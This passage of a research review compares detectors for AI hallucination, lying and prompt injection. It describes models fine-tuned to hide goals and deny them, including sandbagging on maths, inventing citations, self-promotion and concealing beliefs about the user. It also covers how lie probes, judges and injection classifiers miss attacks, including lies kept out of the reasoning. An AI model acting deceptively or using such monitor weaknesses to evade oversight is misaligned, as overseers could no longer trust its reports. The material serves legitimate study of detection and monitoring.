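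By this standard, most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while many more answers on Med-HALT depended on the prompt. This difference could affect detector rankings, because scores such as semantic entropy miss errors that a model repeats every time.

Ganesh and colleagues compared four scores, including perplexity and a variant of P(True). For each benchmark, they tested whether the average score differed between right and wrong answers, and between stable and unstable ones. On the three main benchmarks, the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 11 of 12 stability tests but only six of 12 correctness tests. They conclude that the detectors measure consistency and not correctness, which is too strong given that half of the correctness tests found a difference. The tests compare averages across models, and the study doesn't rank the scores by AUROC or show that their ranking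 reverses between prompts.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that the type of error matters. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, they re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. They call a wrong answer a semantic illusion if some equivalent prompt produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt. If no prompt produces the right answer but the model expresses doubt under at least one of them, they count the case as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels from 30 (a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.8).

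The model's own words were the most useful signal for detecting expressed uncertainty, while differences in meaning worked best for semantic illusions and internal states worked best for confabulations. Detectors also flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of hallucination, so a benchmark that counts "I'm not sure, but maybe" as a hallucination will favour detectors that respond to hedging. OpenHalDet leaves such answers out.

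Kim and colleagues interpret a semantic illusion as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge. This is doubtful for some questions, because for the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly under only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama under only 13%, and a few of those answers could be lucky guesses. Trying more prompts can also change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured mix of errors depends partly on how many prompts the researchers try.

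## Four lie detectors on 31 models and on models trained to lie

Most of the deceptive answers in the previous section came from models whose prompts instructed or pressured them to deceive. Developers worry more about a model that acquires a hidden aim in training and denies it when asked. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute compared four lie detectors on both kinds of lie. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, whether or not the model means to mislead anyone.

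Earlier detectors had done well on prompted lies, but mostly on models no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B. In 2025 Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that a leading type of probe worked poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggested that probes might fail on more capable models. A result from one model could not show that capability was the cause, because that model differs from the others in many other ways.

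### The four detectors

The judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. It receives the whole transcript, including the monitored model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), but not the system prompt, which may contain an instruction to lie. It rates its confidence that the answer was a lie on a scale from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as an alarm. Cooney and colleagues chose that threshold by judgement and did not tune it.

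The Unrelated Questions classifier uses answer probabilities and follows a 2023 design by Pacchiardi and colleagues. After the monitored model has given its answer, the developer asks it 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with that answer, and records for each one

log P(yes) − log P(no)

A logistic regression then learns which patterns in these 50 numbers tend to follow a lie. The method needs replies without reasoning, so three models that always reason first have no score.

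The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed at Apollo Research, is an instruction-pair probe like those in the previous section.

For the new Did-You-Lie probe, Cooney and colleagues first instruct the model to answer honestly, to lie but admit it when asked, or to lie and keep denying it. They then ask it which country a famous city is in, followed by whether it lied, and train the probe on the activations at its "yes" or "no". A "no" can follow either an honest answer or a lie, so the probe has to use more than the word itself.

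Cooney and colleagues refitted the two probes and the classifier for every monitored model, including each one trained to lie. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. They chose the probes' layers and other settings using prompted lies, so the prompted test may favour these detectors.

### Lies on instruction

The prompted test uses trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answers each question twice, once under one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and once under one of 64 that induce a lie through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. This gives about 5,000 answers per model. The main measure is

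balanced accuracy = (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

A detector that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0.5.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the Spearman correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and a composite capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The poor result on Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore doesn't seem to reflect detectors generally getting worse as models become more capable, at least for prompted lies.

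The paper's full table has 32 models, one of which has no index score. The judge ranks first on 27, ties for first on one, and comes last on the other four. Those four (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Gemma 3) don't write out reasoning before they answer, so the judge could use only the answer.

| Monitored model | Judge | Apollo | Did-You-Lie | Unrelated Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
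| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

If a developer chose the judge based on results from Gemma 4 31B and then used it on Llama 3.3 70B, it would score 0.31 below the best detector for Llama, far more than sampling error could explain. Capability doesn't explain the gap either, because the judge scored 0.85 on Qwen3 4B, which has the same index score as Llama. Unlike Llama, Qwen3 4B writes out its reasoning.

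The order of the other three detectors is less stable. Apollo beat Did-You-Lie on 22 models and lost to it on eight. If each comparison were a coin toss, a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so Apollo is probably better on average, but this doesn't reliably predict which detector will win on a given model. Did-You-Lie and Unrelated Questions each won on 13 models and tied on three.

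Small changes to a probe can also reverse this order. When Cooney and colleagues asked the model whether it had been honest instead of whether it had lied, Did-You-Lie's median score fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, but its score on DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.87 to 0.73, well below Apollo's. They also retrained Apollo on the more varied prompt pairs from Natarajan and colleagues. This lowered Apollo's score on Qwen3.5 27B from 0.95 to 0.82 and raised it on Qwen3.6 27B from 0.84 to 0.92. Both changes reversed its order with Did-You-Lie.

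Honest and false answers in this test come with different system prompts, so a detector could tell them apart by the prompt alone, as in the first persona test by von Klinski and colleagues. They also ran a test on Llama 3.3 70B in which earlier examples in the conversation made the false answer more likely than the true one. On that test, Did-You-Lie scored an AUROC of 1.000 and Apollo scored 0.399.

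### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie without being instructed to. They first wrote a system prompt that described a hidden behaviour and told the model to follow it, reason about it openly in its chain of thought, and deny it in its visible answers. They collected responses to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses with the prompt removed. Seven behaviours and two base models, Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B, made 14 combinations. One did not lie consistently, which left 13 trained models.

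One of the models learned that its user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine forms. When the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it states in its reasoning that it knows, but answers that it has no information. Other models underperform on maths questions in English, invent citations on AI safety or subtly promote themselves. The honest answers in the test come from similar questions about things the model has no reason to hide, such as whether it knows the user's age.

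The table gives balanced accuracy, with each detector's rank in brackets. The first column is the median over all models with a score, and the second is the average over the two base models.

| Detector | Prompted lies, all models | Prompted lies, two base models | Trained lies, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.95 (1st) | 0.96 (1st) | 0.82 (1st) |
| Apollo | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.90 (3rd) | 0.52 (3rd) |
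| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 (joint 3rd) | 0.91 (2nd) | 0.65 (2nd) |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.81 (joint 3rd) | 0.78 (4th) | 0.50 (4th) |

Did-You-Lie overtakes Apollo on trained lies when the baseline is the median over all models, but the ranking stays the same when the baseline is the two base models, although a near-tie between the probes becomes a clear gap. The paper's text gives a third baseline, with prompted medians of 0.85 for Apollo and Unrelated Questions and 0.81 for Did-You-Lie "on the same models". These figures don't match the paper's own results for the two base models, so they are weak evidence that training caused a rank reversal.

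The paper gives no confidence intervals for the medians. Each behaviour has 40 to 78 questions that invite a lie, so a true-positive rate near 50% on one trained model has a standard error of about six to eight percentage points. Over 13 models, the judge's lead over Did-You-Lie (0.17) and Did-You-Lie's lead over Apollo (0.13) are probably larger than chance would produce, but chance could produce the difference between 0.52 and 0.50.

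On trained lies, the two probes differ only in balanced accuracy. Both have a median AUROC of 0.75, so Apollo still usually scores a lie higher than an honest answer, but its threshold no longer separates the two. For example, a detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, whatever its AUROC. A developer with labelled answers from the new setting could reset the threshold and might then detect lies about as well with Apollo as with Did-You-Lie. Resetting the threshold would help Unrelated Questions less, because its median AUROC fell from 0.93 on prompted lies to 0.62 on trained lies, taking it from the highest of the three to the lowest.

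### A threshold error in an earlier result

Cooney and colleagues also found a mistake in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold in the original Apollo study, which reported a true-positive rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. The study's probe scores an answer by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the average that 1% of harmless answers exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens of all harmless answers and used the score that 1% of those tokens exceed. When Cooney and colleagues calculated the threshold from the answers' average scores, the true-positive rate on the study's role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

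Pooling tokens from all answers gives long answers more weight. Suppose 97 harmless answers have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and three have five tokens each, all scoring 0.9. The short answers contribute fewer than one token in a thousand, so the pooled threshold can be set just above 0.1, where it flags 3% of harmless answers instead of 1%. Something similar may have happened in the Apollo study. The probe catches fewer lies at the corrected threshold, so that threshold must be higher, and the original must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless answers. The correction did not change the probe's AUROC.

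### Training or the subject of the lie

The prompted lies are about trivia and the trained ones are about the model itself, so the two tests differ in topic as well as training. To separate the effects of topic and training, Cooney and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B the system prompts about the user's gender without fine-tuning it. Apollo scored 0.50 and Unrelated Questions 0.51, while Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 and the judge 0.86 to 0.90. The two older detectors failed on this kind of lie even when it was prompted, and only Did-You-Lie got markedly worse because of the fine-tuning. The check covers one behaviour on one base model, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of the invented citations or the self-promotion.

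Two other results suggest that success on instructed lies is weak evidence of success on other lies. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a probe on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely detected lies the models told without instruction, even though no one had trained them to hide anything. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a 2026 lie-detection contest, reports that each of five linear probes ranked lies as less deceptive than honest answers on at least one dataset unlike its training data.

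### Why the judge did best

Cooney and colleagues verified the lies in a way that gave the judge an advantage. They removed answers in which the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning clearly shows the belief in 60 of them. If the judge catches 54 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40, its true-positive rate is 58%. Removing the 40 raises that rate to 90%.

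The training added to this advantage, because it taught the models to state the belief in their reasoning. In a post about *Did you lie?*, the researchers say that this favours the judge "almost by construction". Some of the lead is probably genuine, since the judge also did best on prompted lies, where no such filter applied. But neither test pushed the models to keep the lie out of their reasoning, as a model trying to avoid detection might.

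Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) had warned about labels of this kind in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. If researchers count only deception that appears in the reasoning, they can't distinguish a detector of deception from one that detects only deceptive words.

### Lie, belief or habit

A detector may also seem to miss a trained lie because the response was wrongly labeled a lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue, may have come to believe that it is green, or may simply have learned to produce the sentence in reply to the question. Only the first case is a lie, so a lie detector should flag only that one. If 40 of every 100 supposed lies were sincere or automatic, a perfect detector would flag only the other 60, and its measured balanced accuracy would be 0.80.

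Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. For instance, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably reacting to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. Behavior produced by prompts is also hard to label. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept to that identity under questioning as if it believed the claim. They also gave it role-play prompts from the MASK benchmark, and it almost always dropped the role when told to stop.

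Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. In many cases, the developers had checked only how the models behaved. Llama 3.3 70B, the most common base for these models, also describes its own behaviour unreliably. Without any special training, it confessed to hidden behaviours such as inventing citations on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

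Cooney and colleagues checked whether their own models' beliefs showed up in tasks outside the training data. The models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases on Qwen3.5 27B and 78% on Qwen3.6 27B, compared with 49% for an earlier model trained to assume a male user. These tasks don't require the belief, so even a model that firmly held it would score below 100%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. That is weaker evidence, because the training also shaped the reasoning, and a model could learn to write "I want to underperform" out of habit. Feminine endings in a French translation are stronger evidence, because they show the belief affecting a different task.

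Any such check is partly circular. To prove that a model's statement contradicts its beliefs, researchers must detect the lie by some other means, so their test contains only lies that some method can detect.

### Liars' Bench

The label problem also affects Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues. Both the Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions had done little better than chance on it in many settings. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, in seven datasets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho note that detectors fail on it especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie.

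One of the datasets asks about dangerous biology and similar subjects. If a model answers correctly under harmless phrasings but wrongly when the question mentions a harmful purpose, the wrong answer counts as a lie. In an early version of this dataset, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong option and then told the user it had done so to obstruct them, so these answers were hardly deceptive.

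Cooney and colleagues had another model check the dataset's reference answers for the Llama 3.3 70B samples. The checking model disagreed with the reference answer for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies, so some supposed lies may be correct answers, or honest mistakes on badly written questions. A separate Liars' Bench dataset draws on the same collection of dangerous questions. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies in that dataset. The activations therefore differ between samples labelled honest and those labelled lies, but if the labels are similarly doubtful, the difference may not reflect dishonesty.

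### Better probes on the same trained models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of the trained models, all based on Qwen3.6 27B, with a larger probe. This probe is a small transformer that uses activations from six layers and every token of the last exchange, and it was trained on 163,016 transcripts of many kinds. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Simpler single-layer probes trained on the same transcripts reached 0.74 to 0.86 at the deeper layers.

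Bad labels therefore can't explain most of Did-You-Lie's failure, since no detector could separate the two groups this well if the labels were mostly arbitrary. The comparison isn't exact, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used different questions and different honest answers, and their probe had access to the chain of thought, which contained the model's secret.

The larger probe's median AUROC over the seven models was 0.90 when the chain of thought was removed and a follow-up question about truthfulness was added. A baseline that only compares the model's probabilities of admitting and denying the lie reached 0.91. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught a median of 37% of the lies.

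The larger probe did worst on the model that underperforms at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63 in this test. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when Hollinsworth and colleagues included an example of the model answering a maths question badly earlier in the conversation. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it without any context, even though it acts on the goal when it does maths. But the example also gives evidence against the model's denial, and the probe's training data consists of statements that contradict the conversations they appear in. So the lie could have become easier to detect without any change in what the model believes.

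## Prompt-injection detectors across three benchmarks

Cooney and colleagues refitted most of their lie detectors for each model they monitored. For prompt injection, developers usually download a small classifier that someone else trained, often on unpublished data. Its rank on a benchmark may then depend on how closely the benchmark resembles training data that the developer has never seen.

Prompt-injection detectors are classifiers that screen the text an agent's tools return, such as emails, calendar entries and product listings. Outsiders write much of this text, and a language model can't reliably tell an instruction planted in it from one the user gave.

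Public tests influence developers' choice of detector. In 2025 Mozilla.ai compared open detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and found PIGuard effective on the emails and tables of BIPIA, a benchmark of planted instructions. Washington University in St. Louis announced in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* that PIGuard had ranked first. Liu tested whether such a result holds for the text that an agent's tools return.

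### Replaying the correct tool calls

Liu ran fifteen detectors and two judge models on three benchmarks. One of them, τ-bench, has no connection with Kendall's τ, the rank statistic.

| Benchmark | Text that the detectors screen | Harmless | Injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool outputs from simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks | 585 | 432 |
| τ-bench | Customer-service records of a simulated shop and airline | 1,533 | 584 |
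| BIPIA | Emails, tables and answers to programming questions | 1,200 | 2,435 |

Both agent benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu first ran these calls without a language model on data containing no attacks, so every output was harmless. Liu then planted attack text in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the same call's output in the clean run.

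A first attempt to label the outputs had searched them for the exact attack text. This failed because AgentDojo rewraps long text when it formats an output, so Liu's script labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless. Detectors that caught this attack would have appeared to raise false alarms.

τ-bench contains no attacks of its own. Liu took 62 from another dataset, InjecAgent, and put them in product names, which a seller on a marketplace could plausibly write. As Liu acknowledges, a different placement, such as customer reviews, might favour other detectors.

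### Reversals at a 1% false-positive rate

The table shows the share of injections that eight of the methods caught, with each method's threshold set separately on each benchmark to give 1% false positives.

| Method | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
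| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

A developer who chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score and then used it to screen AgentDojo's outputs would catch a share of injections 80 percentage points lower than with Horizon-Labs. Sampling error can't explain PIGuard's drop, since its 95% interval is 93.1% to 96.1% on BIPIA and 0% to 4.4% on AgentDojo. Prismor and Sheltron also swap ranks between the two agent benchmarks, with margins almost as large.

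PIGuard failed on AgentDojo as much because it scored harmless outputs too high as because it missed attacks. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the injections but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. It gave its maximum score of 1.00 to one tool output that only confirmed a password change. To reduce false positives to 1%, Liu had to raise the threshold above the high scores of many harmless outputs, and few attacks scored above the new threshold.

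Kendall's τ between the BIPIA and AgentDojo rankings is 0.01, so 52 of the 105 pairs of detectors change order. It is 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, with 38 pairs reversed, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, none of these values differs significantly from zero, so a weak relationship between the rankings remains possible.

The ranking was much more stable when only the attack's wording changed. Liu repeated the AgentDojo test with five other attack templates, keeping the tasks and output format the same. Kendall's τ between the two AgentDojo rankings, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.85, with 8 pairs reversed. However, the two tests were not very different, because two of the new templates are variants of an old one and all eight templates try to make the agent take some action.

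The judges' ranks are less certain. The Llama judge's 95% interval on AgentDojo runs from 26.6% to 75.2%, because a few high-scoring harmless outputs determine its threshold. Liu also used only one judge prompt. When Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave a Llama judge four differently worded prompts, its true-positive rate on injections of this kind ranged from 11% to 93% and its false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

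### What carried over between the agent benchmarks

The detectors' ranking by false-positive rate was much more consistent across benchmarks than their ranking by detection rate. At the default thresholds, Kendall's τ between the false-positive rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's clean outputs and 0.7% of τ-bench's, while ProtectAI v2, a widely used classifier from 2024, flagged 30.1% and 66.9%. On AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2's false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. One exception was Prismor, whose false-positive rate rose from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench.

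Detectors' false alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to their rates on agents' tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. A developer should therefore measure false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs, which takes little work because it requires no attacks.

Detectors can keep the same order by false-positive rate across benchmarks even when their ability to detect injections changes. The false-positive rate depends on each detector's default threshold, and a detector that rarely flags anything will have few false alarms on any benchmark. At its default threshold, for example, Qualifire Sentinel flagged 0.9% of the clean outputs on AgentDojo and none on τ-bench. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it caught 61.1% of the injections on AgentDojo and 21.9% on τ-bench.

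Horizon-Labs also ranked first in detection on both agent benchmarks, so a developer could have used either one to choose the best detector for the other. On BIPIA, PIGuard ranked first and Horizon-Labs third.

### Training inputs that resemble the test

Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form, meaning the kind of text that surrounds an attack, such as a full email, a database record or a bare prompt.

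Liu checked PIGuard's training data, which its developers have published, and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, complete with their emails, tables or code. None of the attack strings in Liu's test appear in that data, but they come from the same generator as the training strings, and BIPIA inserts both sets into the same kinds of text. PIGuard's detection rate was 97.9% when Liu used both halves of BIPIA's attacks and 95.1% on the unseen half alone.

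PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool outputs. This training did not appear to help PIGuard detect the same attacks in τ-bench's product names. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of the 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the nine attacks absent from its training data.

This comparison holds the surrounding text fixed, which makes it better evidence than a comparison between benchmarks. But it depends on only nine unseen attacks. If Liu used all 62 attacks equally often, the nine account for about 85 outputs, and the standard error on 55.8% is at least five percentage points. A large benefit from familiar attack text is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The nine unseen attacks may also happen to be easier to detect.

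By contrast, Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, apparently without training on their attacks. Its developers released the script that assembles its training set, and Liu searched the five sources that contain injections in documents or tool responses and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks. Like the agent benchmarks, its training data contains structured tool outputs with planted instructions.

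The two audits can confirm overlap, as with PIGuard and BIPIA, but they can't rule it out. Liu's search for exact copies would miss a paraphrase or a new attack made from the same template. Comparing two detectors also can't establish the cause of a ranking across fifteen. Horizon-Labs and PIGuard also differ in their underlying model and in how much text they can process at once.

Some of the other detectors fit the explanation less easily. Sheltron's documentation says its developers trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prismor caught 72.2%, though its documentation mentions no such training. Liu suggests that Prismor succeeded because AgentDojo's attacks address the model explicitly, much like the direct prompts in Prismor's training data. That is plausible, but it extends "form" to cover the wording of the attack as well as the text around it,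 which makes the explanation harder to refute.

Researchers have more control when they train the detectors themselves. Fomin trained linear probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, and tested them both with and without other examples from the test dataset in the training data. Leaving the test dataset out of training lowered the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.996 to 0.912, and the drop across four models was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from, using the model's activations, with up to 96.6% accuracy. Since 11 of the datasets Fomin scored contain only attacks or only harmless text, identifying the dataset is often enough to label a prompt correctly.

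Removing 14 features identified as shortcuts hardly changed the AUROC, so Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the whole fall. Leaving a dataset out of the probe's training lowered accuracy on that dataset by 25.4 percentage points in one case but only 1.2 in another.

Harmless training text matters in the same way. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, fine-tuned a DeBERTa classifier on injections and ordinary prompts, then tested it on harmless prompts about computer security and AI instructions. They wrote 600 of these prompts and took 872 from public collections. After they added 419 of their own harmless examples to the training data, the false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. Only the training data had changed, so this is strong evidence that a detector can learn to pass harmless text from one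 source without learning to pass text on the same subject from another.

Two ready-made classifiers ranked in opposite orders on the same two sets of prompts. ProtectAI v2 flagged 8.3% of the public prompts, while Llama Guard 3-1B, a general safety classifier from Meta, flagged 23.7%. On the written prompts, ProtectAI v2 flagged 41.0% and Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 9.7%.

### The aim and wording of the attack

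BIPIA's attacks also differ from AgentDojo's in their goals. AgentDojo's all try to make the agent act, while many of BIPIA's only try to change how it answers or to make it do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard was the only method to catch more than 39% of the attacks that ask for an unrelated task. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that try to change the answer, compared with 1% for the Qwen judge, but on one group of attacks involving code, Sheltron caught 16% and the judge 61%. Which of the two ranks higher on BIPIA therefore depends on the mix of attacks. The judge's prompt covered only actions and tasks that the user had not requested, which may explain part of its weakness.

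*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) leaves out some BIPIA attacks, such as instructions to recommend a book, because a detector is arguably right to consider them harmless. Liu counts missing these same attacks as an error. A detector that looks for harmful content will therefore rank higher under Biswas's rule than under Liu's.

Biswas tested ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and proposes another explanation for their failures, which is that they react to harmful wording rather than to planted instructions. A small experiment presented harmless-sounding and harmful-sounding instructions, both alone and inside a document. The larger Prompt Guard 2's results support this explanation. Its average scores for the harmless-sounding instructions were 0.001 alone and 0.005 in a document, compared with 0.105 and 0.072 for the harmful-sounding ones. ProtectAI v2 gave the harmless-sounding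 instructions 0.523 alone but 0.070 in a document, so the surrounding text mattered more for this detector, as expected from Liu's account. Meaningless padding of the same length did not lower the score, which rules out length as the cause of the drop.

In the main test, Biswas set each detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on direct prompts and left it unchanged. On BIPIA's emails and tables, ProtectAI v2's false-positive rate rose to 39.7%, while the smaller Prompt Guard 2's rose only to 2.7%. ProtectAI v2 had the higher AUROC on direct prompts (0.88 to 0.78) but the lower one on planted instructions that change the assistant's answer (0.42 to 0.59).

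The attacks that these detectors missed got average scores of about 0.01 or less, so a developer could not catch them by sending uncertain cases to a person. The scores are low partly because a missed attack must score below the detector's threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. But Biswas found that the misses scored at most half the threshold.

### How rare attacks are

Shire and Kim show how the share of real attacks among the alarms, known as precision, depends on how often attacks occur. If there are r harmless inputs for every attack,

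precision = true-positive rate / (true-positive rate + r × false-positive rate)

| Harmless inputs per attack | DeBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 999 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

At 999 harmless inputs per attack, DeBERTa raises about 13 false alarms for each attack it catches, although it looks excellent on a test set with roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. The formula also shows that making attacks rarer can't by itself change which of two detectors has the higher precision at fixed thresholds. Precision depends on r and on the ratio of the false-positive rate to the true-positive rate, so the detector with the lower ratio has the higher precision at every r.

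The rarity of attacks can still change which detector a developer should choose, because it requires stricter thresholds, at which the detectors may rank differently. Shire and Kim report such a reversal, with DistilBERT scoring 0.937 and DeBERTa 0.850 on the part of the AUROC below a 10% false-positive rate. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which DeBERTa catches 98.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and DistilBERT catches 96.3%. Since a detector catches at least as many attacks at higher false-positive rates, DeBERTa's average detection rate from 0% to 10% should be at least 0.886.

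### Classifiers for harmful content

The ranking of guard models that look for harmful content instead of injections also changes between domains, though less than that of injection detectors. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of these models on examples based on safety policies from eight domains and ranked them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. A guard built on GPT-4o ranked first on social media, IBM's Granite Guardian models on finance, law and education, and MDJudge 2 on cybersecurity.

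However, the guards' ranking stayed mostly the same across domains. Kendall's τ, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.77 between messaging platforms and finance and 0.58 between messaging platforms and code. One possible reason is that a single procedure generated the examples for every domain, so they differed much more in subject than in form. Another is that guards that flag very little get a low F1 at a fixed threshold, and some of these guards flagged almost nothing in any domain.

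The order changed far more when the prompts came from a new source. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones that present harmful requests in professional language. Qwen3Guard-8B led on the public prompts with 91.0% accuracy but scored 33.8% on the new ones, behind four other models. For the nine models with both scores, Kendall's τ between the two rankings is about 0.06. Young suspected that some developers had trained their models on the public prompts but could not prove it.

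Differences in strictness may explain part of this reversal. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful, so a guard that flags more will tend to score higher, and one that flagged them all would have scored 93%. The two leaders on the new prompts, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts in the full test, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard.

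## Activation probes after the monitored model is updated

Updating the monitored model leaves a text classifier's score for a prompt unchanged, but it can change a probe's score. A linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the vector of activations at one layer, and w and b are numbers that the developer fitted on activations from one particular set of model weights. Nothing in training gives the 700th number in x a standard meaning, so two separately trained models use their coordinates differently. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, but on trivia questions the moved probes did no better than chance.

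A developer may quantize a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits and reduces the resources needed to run it. They may also fine-tune it on new data, often with LoRA, which learns a small correction to the weights, or replace it with its next public release. An update starts from the old weights, so the coordinates keep much of their meaning and an old probe often still works to some extent. Refitting the probe for each model, as Li and colleagues did in OpenHalDet, requires labelled data. A frozen probe keeps its old w and b, so it needs no new labels.

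### AUROC after quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The study used separate probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Duan calls the XSTest task "refusal compliance", although its labels mark what a model should refuse, not what it did refuse.

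For each task, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers and tried 12 updates. Three of the updates were quantized versions that existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 pairs of probe and update. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 4-bit and 8-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
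| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a 4-bit model) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

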